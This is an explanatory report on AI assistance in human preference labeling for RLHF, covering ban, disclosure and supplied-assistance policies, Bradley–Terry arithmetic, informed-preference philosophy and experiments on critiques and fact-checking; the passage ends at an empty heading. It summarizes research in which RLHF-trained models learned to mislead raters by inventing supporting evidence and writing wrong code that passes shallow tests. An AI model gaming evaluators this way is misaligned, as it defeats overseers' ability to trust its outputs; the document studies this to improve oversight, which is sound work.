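# Banning, Disclosing and Modeling AI Assistance in Human Preference Judgments

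## How preference labels are made and what counts as AI assistance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing. At that stage, a model only continues the text it receives, and it reproduces the flaws of its sources along with their strengths. Developers therefore train it further. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. That record is a preference label. Most raters are contractors, and OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand of them, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) describes in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

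Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method.

Two later changes complicated this arrangement. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, any rater could paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which was better. Meanwhile, the answers became harder to judge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a preference dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters of science answers to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have software engineering experience. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that as models take on harder tasks, people have more trouble verifying the output, and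 raters who cannot verify it may reward answers that merely look good. A rater can therefore use a chatbot either to skip the work or to do it better, and a developer who sees only the finished labels cannot easily tell which happened.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

In an invented example, a user with flu is already taking paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and asks whether it is safe to add a cold remedy. Answer A tersely warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol and gives the usual limit for a healthy adult, 4 grams in 24 hours. Answer B gives the same warning in a warmer tone and with a clearer layout, but puts the limit at 6 grams. That dose could damage the user's liver, and there is no sign of the error in the wording.

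*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and to justify the score in a sentence or two. Three to five people rated each pair. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged the three and rounded the result.

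Before training, developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary signal, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", which discards much of this detail. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the alternative. If both answers about paracetamol had given the limit as 6 grams, one would still have been labeled "chosen".

The next step follows a method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and that Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, treats as canonical. The researchers, working at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs per ranking. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for any response to a prompt. They then had the main model answer prompts that had no human labels.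 The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Raters therefore never see most of the answers that their labels influence. If the reward model learns from items like the paracetamol pair that raters prefer warmth and clear layout, it will reward those qualities in other medical answers, including ones with errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the main model on the labels without a separate reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that these methods still depend on human preference data, so the source of the labels still matters.

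### The Bradley–Terry formula

To learn scores from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 10 and 9. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation".

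Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to raters' choices. Suppose the reward model currently scores Answer A at 2 and Answer B at 1, so it predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the rater picks A, and 1.31 if the rater misses the dosage error and picks B. Training changes the scores to reduce this loss. The effect on the gap between the scores is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the mistaken one. The mistaken label therefore has nearly three times the effect of the correct one, in the wrong direction.

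With many labels on the same pair, the fitted gap is the one whose predicted share of choices matches the observed share. Imagine that 100 raters judge the paracetamol pair without help, and only 27 notice the error and pick A. Taken alone, those labels fit a gap of −1, which puts the dangerous answer ahead. If the same 100 people first see a quotation from the medicine's leaflet and 73 pick A, the fitted gap becomes +1. The answers have not changed, but the basic formula has no term for how a rater reached a choice, so it treats both sets of labels as draws from one population unless a statistician adds a term for assistance.

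### Kinds of help, from spelling to delegation

"AI assistance" covers anything from correcting a comma to supplying the verdict. The kinds of help below are ordered by how much of the judgment they leave to the rater, from all of it to none.

| Kind of help | What the rater gets on the paracetamol item | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and translation | A tidier version of the rater's own comment, or both answers in the rater's language | Everything that bears on the choice |
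| Web search | Links to pages about paracetamol doses | Find the right page, notice the conflict, choose |
| Selected evidence | A quoted line from a leaflet giving the 4-gram limit | Compare the quotation with both answers, choose |
| Explanation | The claims in each answer, with an account of how the evidence bears on them | Decide whether the account is sound, choose |
| Critique | A statement that Answer B overstates the safe dose | Check the criticism, look for faults it leaves out, choose |
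| Suggested verdict | "Answer A is better", perhaps with a confidence figure | Accept it or overrule it |
| Delegation | A choice to submit as one's own | Nothing |

Several of these categories come from an assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind to help people check facts. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes passages word for word, reasons about each claim, and gives a judgment with a confidence score. The researchers could show raters any part of this output and hide the rest. They call search results and quotations "less leading" and forms that add a judgment and a confidence score "more leading". Their raters judged the accuracy of single sentences rather than comparing pairs of answers, but a comparison tool could use the same parts. They also built a debate format, in which the rater sees two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. This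 format is hard to place in the table because it supplies a lot of argument but no single recommendation.

The order matters most when the AI is wrong. Suppose the assistant concludes that 6 grams is safe. A rater who sees the quoted leaflet can read the figure 4 and disagree, but one who sees only "Answer B is better" has nothing to check it against and may do worse than with no help, which is what over-reliance means. The order is based on the form of the help, though, and only roughly reflects its influence on the rater. An assistant that selects the evidence can determine the rater's judgment by leaving out the decisive line. And a search engine that shows an AI-written summary above its links gives the rater an explanation even if they only wanted a web search.

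An unassisted label is one that a rater gives without help from a generative AI system on that item. An assisted label is one that a rater gives after seeing AI output about the item. Ordinary web search leaves a label unassisted, but evidence selected by an AI makes it assisted. A label also counts as mildly assisted if the rater reads both answers through an AI translation, because the translation may make a clumsy answer smooth. Using AI to correct the spelling of a comment after the rater has chosen doesn't affect the choice, but it does change the comment, which matters to a developer who uses written critiques as well as choices. Existing rules differ. Wang and colleagues encouraged web search and prohibited language-model tools, while the OpenAI document that Cox obtained bars the people who review other contractors' work from using even Grammarly and AI translation.

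The paracetamol item also mixes two sorts of judgment. The safe dose has a correct answer, so a pharmacist could establish a reference label for it, meaning a carefully verified answer used to score raters. Whether a warm tone is worth a longer read is a matter of taste. The leaflet quotation helps raters judge only the dose. A suggested verdict covers both judgments, so it can correct a rater's factual error but also replace the rater's own preference about tone and length.

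### Three policies

Assistance differs in who chose it and who knows about it, as well as in form. Supplied assistance is built into the rating tool, where the developer can log it. Declared assistance is help the rater chose and reported. Undeclared assistance is help the rater used without reporting it, whether or not the rules allowed it. These differences distinguish the three policies a developer can adopt.

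Under a ban, raters must judge without AI, and the developer stores every label as unassisted. Any AI use that continues is undeclared. If a rater asks a chatbot about the two answers and then submits A, the dataset records a human preference for A but not the use of the chatbot.

A developer can instead permit assistance and record it. Raters may use any AI they choose, or only approved kinds, and they report what they used on each item. The record for the paracetamol pair might read "A preferred; asked a chatbot for the maximum dose". Its accuracy depends on the rater's honesty and memory, and on a form that distinguishes asking for a fact from asking which response is better.

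Under the third policy, the developer supplies the assistance through the tool, choosing the AI system and which parts of its output raters see. The tool can log what appeared on the screen and when, and whether the rater changed an earlier choice after seeing it. It can also withhold assistance on a random share of items, or collect a choice before and after the assistance appears. An item judged both with and without assistance is called double-labeled, and the developer can compare its two labels directly.

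A developer may combine these policies. For example, it can show every rater a leaflet quotation and prohibit every other use of AI. It then has to worry about undeclared use, just as it would under a plain ban.

### Labels that an AI makes alone

A developer can also replace the rater with an AI system that reads both answers and picks one, then train on its choice. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says this costs less than a cent per prompt, against one to ten dollars or more for a human preference, and that GPT-4-class models made it reliable enough to use. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model applies a written set of principles, is the earliest documented case at large scale. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about the two kinds of data, that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. On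 the paracetamol item, for example, tired raters will make scattered mistakes, while an AI that has the maximum dose wrong is likely to make the same mistake on every item that depends on that dose.

A dataset can contain both AI-only and human labels without any of them being AI-assisted. In a scheme that Jain and colleagues call hybridization, the AI rates the items it is confident about and people rate the rest. Each label then comes from either the AI or a person, and the developer knows which. In an assisted label, the AI and a person both contribute to the same choice.

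*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes the separation by giving human labels one set of preference probabilities and AI labels another, with bias wherever the two differ. Assisted labels fit neither set, because their probabilities depend on the AI, the rater, and how far the rater defers to the AI on each item. Delegated labels follow the AI's probabilities but are stored in the human part of the dataset, so the developer pays the human rate for labels from a model it did not choose, using a prompt it never saw.

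## Arguments about whether purely human labels are the right goal

A ban on AI help assumes that a preference label should record which answer a person picks when left alone, in which case any AI help spoils it. Another view is that the label should record which answer a person would pick after understanding both. On that view, a rater who missed the dosage error has given a worse label than one who read the leaflet. Some of the arguments below depend on which view a developer takes, while others concern what happens in training and apply either way.

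### People as the source of information about people

Developers collect preference labels to learn what people want, and people are the source of that information because a human preference must be held by a human. An AI can only predict what people want, so a label that includes its opinion is partly a guess about the evidence the label is supposed to provide. The conclusion is that raters should work without AI. The argument's first premises are hard to dispute. Even Jain and colleagues, who build assistants for raters, write that in cases defined by human preferences, people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI.

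The best reply is that a label is a report of a preference, and raters can misreport. Someone who cares about safety above all but picks the 6-gram answer has misreported their preference. Raters also often have to judge for someone else. The contractor who judges the paracetamol pair doesn't have flu and has to estimate what a stranger with flu would want. People vary in how well they do this, and help might improve their estimates. Jain and colleagues use their premise to argue that people should stay involved, which is a weaker conclusion than that they should work unassisted. They expect that the human role may shift, for example to writing the rules that AI raters follow or checking those raters' work.

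A second argument for unassisted labels is that there is no reason to pay a person to consult an AI. If the AI's output is good enough to rely on, the developer can use the AI's labels directly at a small fraction of the price. Otherwise, the output will mislead the rater.

This argument holds against delegation, where the rater is paid but adds nothing to the label. It is weaker against other kinds of help, because an assistant can be good enough at one part of the task and not at another. For example, an AI can be good at finding the relevant line of a leaflet but bad at guessing how much a sick person minds a brusque tone. Its reliability also varies from item to item. Jain and colleagues' AI rater did better than their human raters overall, but worse on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. A person and an AI with different weaknesses can produce a better label together than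 either would alone, although they don't always do so.

### Circular evidence

Preference labels are useful in training because they give the developer information that the model's own output could not. But the AI assistant a rater consults is usually a similar model, trained on similar text, and may even be the model that wrote the answers. To the extent that the assistant shapes the label, the developer receives the model's existing tendencies as evidence of what people like. For example, if both the model in training and the rater's assistant favor long, warm answers, the labels will favor them too, and the next model will write more of them.

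*Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how RLHF can strengthen a model's misaligned biases, illustrates why developers need an outside check. The researchers had used AI judges and wanted to verify that a preference for biased responses was not just a quirk of those judges. They recruited 20 people through the crowdworking platform Prolific and asked each to pick the best and worst of four responses for each of 50 prompts. If those people had quietly asked a chatbot, their answers could not have served as the check.

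Defenders of AI assistance can reply that whether it is circular depends on what the AI gives the rater. A bare verdict adds no outside information, but a line from a medicine's leaflet does, even if a model found it. A model can also supply evidence against its own work. In the experiments reported in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques, including critiques of the models' own summaries. The same experiments also partly support the other side, because the models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw, and the gap didn't appear to shrink in larger models. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a rater who reads a critique still can't tell which flaws the model recognized and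 left out.

### Errors that do not average out

Developers often collect several labels per item because individual raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. This works only if the raters make their mistakes independently, and raters who use the same assistant repeat its mistakes. Assistance can therefore make every rater more accurate and still make the combined label less accurate.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented example. Nine raters judge an item that has a correct answer. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five of them are, and the probability of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

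C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. The sum is about 90%. Now give all nine the same assistant, which is right 85% of the time, and suppose they always follow it. Each rater has improved from 70% to 85%. The majority, however, has dropped from 90% to 85%, because the nine votes are now copies of one.

Real raters would follow the assistant only sometimes. In the table below, each rater follows it on a fixed share of items, chosen at random, and judges the rest as before. The figures are invented in the same way.

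| How often each rater follows the assistant | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 90% |
| One time in five | 73% | 91% |
| Half the time | 77.5% | 87% |
| Always | 85% | 85% |

A little deference to the assistant slightly improves the panel's accuracy, but more deference reduces it. A developer who tracked only individual labelers' accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the panel's decline. A similar problem arises even when each item gets only one label, because the reward model can learn a mistake that the assistant repeats across many items.

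The shared-error argument is weak because it assumes that unassisted raters make independent mistakes, and they share mistakes too. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data, individual raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. By the formula above, five independent raters at 75.1% would have reached about 90%. The comparison is rough, since the number of ratings varied and the researchers counted ties as "inaccurate", but a gap that large suggests that many raters got the same sentences wrong. If voting adds only five or six points, an assistant that adds fifteen points to each rater's accuracy may make the panel more accurate even when everybody follows it. The shared-error argument therefore gives developers a reason to measure how much errors overlap with and without assistance,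 but it doesn't establish in advance which will be worse.

### Preferences formed in ignorance

The leading argument for assisted labels, like the first argument against them, starts from the goal of learning what people want. A rater who picks an answer without noticing that it recommends a dangerous dose doesn't want a dangerous dose. A choice that depends on a false belief about the options therefore doesn't show what the rater wants. Many errors in AI answers are too hard for raters to find alone, so on those items the developer can learn what raters want only by helping them.

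The economist John Harsanyi worked out a version of the second premise in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He separates a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He calls actual preferences that disagree with the informed ones "mistaken preferences". In an example close to the paracetamol item, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when medicine A is. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks welfare economists and moral philosophers should go by informed preferences.

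A simple form of this idea has an odd consequence. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on using such theories to guide AI, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no wish to look. The philosopher Peter Railton's account avoids the problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In the formula that Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my actual situation, would want me to want it.

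The cinema problem also arises in rating. A rater who has just read the leaflet no longer needs an answer to explain the 4-gram limit and may find the explanation tedious, though the user with flu still needs it. Better-informed raters can therefore undervalue explanations, unless they are told to judge, as Railton's adviser would, what would serve someone who hasn't read the leaflet.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full theory unworkable, and *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four of Sobel's reasons. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Second, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can prevent a fair judgment of another. The informed self might therefore have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but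 it might then be unable to judge each life as it felt from within. Third, this process might drive the informed self insane. Fourth, an informed self used to perfection might decide that its ordinary counterpart was better off dead.

Connie Rosati, whose objections Norlin (1995) explains in a review, argues that what is good for me has to connect with what I care about. But to understand all my options, the adviser may need emotional capacities that I lack, and may then care about things that don't matter to me. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness, and someone able to do both might have no settled character from which to prefer either.

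Most of these objections concern the choice between whole lives, but a person can compare two answers about cold remedies without having lived two lives. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require full information, and that Rosati might accept a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Even Sobel later defended the basic reason for considering informed desires, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), which is that they respond to what an option would really be like. Sobel compares the idea to a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organizers might have people cleanse their palates and might vary the order of the flavors, without aiming at a particular winner.

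Rosati's first objection does apply here. If an assistant changes what a rater cares about, as well as what the rater knows, the label is no longer evidence of the rater's own preference.

A more basic problem for the argument is that Harsanyi defines informed preference by all the relevant information, and an assistant supplies only some. Learning one more true fact can move a person further from the choice they would make if they knew every fact. If Answer A also had a small error and the assistant mentioned only that one, the rater would know more than before but be more likely to choose the dangerous answer. Harsanyi calls informed preferences "theoretical constructs", meaning that nobody can observe them directly. An assisted label is still an actual preference. It may contain fewer mistakes than an unassisted one, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be shown by testing.

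### Rewarding what looks good

Another argument for assistance is that raters who can't check an answer train the model to look right even when it is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of what people really want. OpenAI used it in a 2022 article to explain why it was building critique tools, and warned of "errors we systematically fail to notice", such as a bug in a large program or a false statement in a long essay.

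One reply is that a developer can hire subject experts, as NVIDIA did for its science and code ratings, though this is expensive and stops working when the answers become too hard for the experts. Another is that raters with an assistant still miss errors, just different ones. A model trained on their labels learns to avoid the errors that a rater with an assistant can catch, but training doesn't discourage the errors that both miss. If the assistant resembles the model, it may miss the same errors that the model tends to make. This second reply has some merit, but unassisted raters have blind spots too, and a developer who chooses them has to show that theirs are smaller.

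### Whether any label is untouched

Defenders of assistance sometimes argue that no label is pure, because a rater's answer already depends on the instructions, training and screen layout that the developer chose. On this view, AI help is one more influence among many, and a ban can't protect the rater's natural preference because there is no uninfluenced preference to protect.

There is good support for the premise that human labels may not reflect genuine preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever was in front of them. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate". The researchers then removed the raters with the most inconsistent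 answers from two sets of human feedback on AI output. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

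Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and deliberately changed people's answers. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these point values, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to care about. They then tried to change how participants used those values to choose between paths.

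The same points can support opposite choices, depending on the rule used to compare paths. Partial return adds up the points within each path, while regret measures how far the moves fell short of the best ones available. The researchers use a lottery as an example. Under partial return, a winning ticket is better than a losing one, but under regret, buying a ticket was a poor decision even if it won. They tried three ways of steering people toward one rule or the other.

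The researchers first displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. Choices moved significantly toward the rule whose number was shown (39 and 43 people in the two groups, 42 in a control group). Next they taught people to calculate one of the numbers, with ten people per group. In the same game, this training shifted choices toward whichever rule was taught. In a new game, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group.

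Finally, they changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved people slightly toward regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two altered questions moved people significantly in the intended direction, and one moved them significantly toward a rule the researchers had not intended. In most comparisons, the altered choices helped a learning algorithm recover the game's true values more often.

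Most of these groups were tiny, and raters of chatbot answers don't start with a points table. The experiments still show that an interface can change people's choices even when what they are supposed to value stays fixed, and that a few words can be enough to do it. A developer who bans AI to keep labels natural should also consider how the wording of the on-screen question could affect them.

It doesn't follow that all influences are equally acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to find and reduce the effects of wording and presentation order, because a model shouldn't learn them, and they don't think existing distortions justify adding another. AI help also differs from a badly worded question, which is the same for every item, because the assistant reads the two answers and can push the annotator toward a particular one. So the argument rules out the uninfluenced label as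 an ideal, but it doesn't settle whether a given kind of help makes labels better or worse.

### Telling information from persuasion

If some influences are acceptable, a developer needs a way to identify them. A natural proposal is that an assistant informs a rater when relevant facts change the rater's choice, and persuades when something else changes it, such as a confident tone. The rater may not be able to tell which happened, so the developer needs a test that doesn't rely on the rater's own account.

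Where a correct answer exists, the developer can test whether raters rely too much on the AI by checking their judgments on items the AI got wrong. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, raters who saw search results and quotations passed this test, while raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict did not. The test is imperfect because the researchers sorted items by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so an item could count as an AI error even if every quotation raters saw was accurate and useful.

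Most preference labels have no reference label to compare against, so the test can't be used on them. A developer could instead have the assistant argue for one answer to some raters and for the other answer to the rest. If it moves both groups equally far on a question of fact, its influence can't come from the facts alone. On a question of taste, the same result is ambiguous, because there may be good reasons on both sides and raters may learn something real from either set.

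Sobel's ice-cream tasting suggests judging the procedure instead, without looking at its effect. The organizers decide how to cleanse palates before they know which flavor this will favor. Similarly, a developer can decide in advance that the tool will show the dosage section of the official leaflet for every question about a medicine. The developer can't have chosen that rule to favor a particular answer. An assistant that reads both answers before deciding what to show could select facts that favor one of them, even if everything it shows is true.

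### Splitting a judgment into facts and values

A popular compromise lets AI help with the facts and leaves the values to the rater. OpenAI's article describes this as the long-term aim, with assistants doing the mental work of evaluation so that people can concentrate on communicating their preferences. A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a more ambitious version, in which an AI models how a person decides, separates their values from their factual beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its more accurate ones and runs the decision again. The commenter admits that human decision-making is messy and that getting coherent values out of it is hard.

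The simple version works on the original paracetamol pair because the leaflet quotation bears only on the dose, but it can fail when both answers are accurate. If Answer B also gave the limit as 4 grams, it would still be warmer and better laid out, and Answer A would still be blunt and short. An assistant that may state only facts could tell the rater that people sometimes overdose by accident when they take two products that both contain paracetamol, or that people with a fever find dense text hard to follow. Neither statement mentions the answers, but the first makes A's blunt warning seem more valuable, and the second favors B's clear layout. By choosing which fact to show, the assistant influences the part of the judgment that the split was supposed to reserve for the rater.

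Research on how people form opinions suggests why this would work. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on an account from political psychology in which a person holds many considerations, often in conflict, and answers from whichever are salient at the time. They point out that "helpful" means "informative" to one rater and "emotionally supportive" to another. A true statement about accidental overdoses can change which of these meanings a rater has in mind without correcting any mistake.

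Asking the assistant to mention every relevant fact doesn't solve this, because deciding what is relevant involves deciding what matters. A stricter rule would let the assistant check only claims that appear in the answers. This blocks both statements, but it also prevents the assistant from pointing out omissions a rater would want to know about, such as neither answer warning that people with liver disease may need a lower limit.

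Philosophy does not supply a clean boundary between facts and values either. Railton (1986) argues in *Moral realism* that the two need not be separate. If what is good for a person is a matter of fact, an assistant that may state any fact may also state that Answer A is better for this user. Developers who want to limit the assistant to facts therefore have to draw a practical line. For example, they could allow help only with claims that a named reference source can settle, and select those claims by a rule written before anyone sees the answers. If the assistant chooses which facts to show after reading both answers, the developer should treat the whole label as assisted, including the part about tone.

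## Experiments on judgments that have a correct answer

When researchers already know the right answers, they can test whether AI assistance makes raters more accurate. They give an AI assistant to some raters but not others, and score everyone against reference labels. The tasks in these experiments, such as finding bugs in code or checking facts, resemble the factual side of rating AI output.

### Critiques of summaries and code

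*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments behind OpenAI's article on critiques. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and listed every flaw they could find. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, sometimes with a deliberate flaw.

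The planted flaws give the clearest test, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Raters found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Across all the summaries, assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted raters, so the increase was not just false alarms. But the largest increase was in minor flaws, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

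Two years later, another OpenAI team (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* compared it with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. In the assisted condition, contractors received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then scored the critiques without knowing who had written them.

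Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. The contractors contributed mainly by deleting CriticGPT's comments. The combined critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of unassisted contractors. Developers therefore have a reason to keep people involved if they want to avoid false bug reports, but could use CriticGPT alone if they only want to find as many real bugs as possible.

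The same team used CriticGPT to recheck old human ratings. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless and, where CriticGPT flagged a problem, asked a person to review the answer with the critique. The reviewer lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There were also no reference labels, so a reviewer who lowered a rating may have seen a real error or simply believed the critique.

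### Answers that fool unassisted raters

These experiments take the answers as given, but in practice developers train models to earn raters' approval, which can change how hard the answers are to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on raters who had no AI help. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

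Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the version of the question task where the reward model had learned from earlier human judgments of the same kind of answer, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On the programming task, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write incorrect code that passed the simple tests raters tended to run.

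This supports the argument that raters who can't check an answer train models to look right. The test was harsh, though, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and few people can read that much in three minutes. For the programs, the researchers replaced human labels in training with a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had checked little more than that. No rater had an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show whether assisted raters would have resisted the same tricks.

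Time limits also complicate comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to check a court case against a list of requirements, and the software recorded any unfinished requirement as satisfied. An assistant could therefore raise people's accuracy just by helping them read faster, without improving their judgment.

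### Fact-checking with a little or a lot of help

The most detailed test of supplied assistance is the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, published in October 2025 and later revised. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable attempts that produced that verdict. For example, if 40 attempts were usable and 30 of them resulted in "accurate", the confidence was 75%.

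The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. On those figures alone, a developer might as well dismiss the raters. But as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than people's did. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. So the researchers kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences, where it was right about 92.4% of the time, and used the raters' votes on these 280:

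(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%

This routing gains 1.6 points over the AI alone, or about 30 sentences. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Routing also requires the AI's confidence estimates to be fairly reliable, which is not true of every AI rater.

The researchers next tested whether an assistant could help people on the sentences where it did worse than they did. They split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. All raters could search the web. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 hard sentences, both overall and split by whether the AI's own verdict was right, even for raters who never saw that verdict.

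| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right but far worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so their overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7% overall), so the assistant probably helped by picking out the relevant lines.

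### Why quotations misled raters less than verdicts

A rater can use an accurate quotation to reach the right answer even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, as with the leaflet in the paracetamol example. But if the rater also sees the AI's reasoning and verdict, accepting the verdict takes less effort than checking the quotation against the sentence.

Routing made this problem worse because it sent raters the sentences on which the AI was least sure, and the AI was wrong on about two in five of them. Raters over-relied on the AI's verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but a verdict shown by itself did no statistically significant harm. The over-reliance occurred even though the tutorial told raters that the assistant made mistakes and the screen labeled its verdict "could be incorrect".

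The evidence that reasoning with verdicts misleads people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. The harm when the AI was wrong had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The overall improvement from quotations had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only significant improvement among nine forms of help. If none of the nine worked, at least one result that strong would still appear about 19% of the time in independent tests, though this figure is approximate because the tests shared a baseline group. Raters who saw quotations also did not do significantly better overall than most of the other assisted groups.

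### Practice removed the benefit

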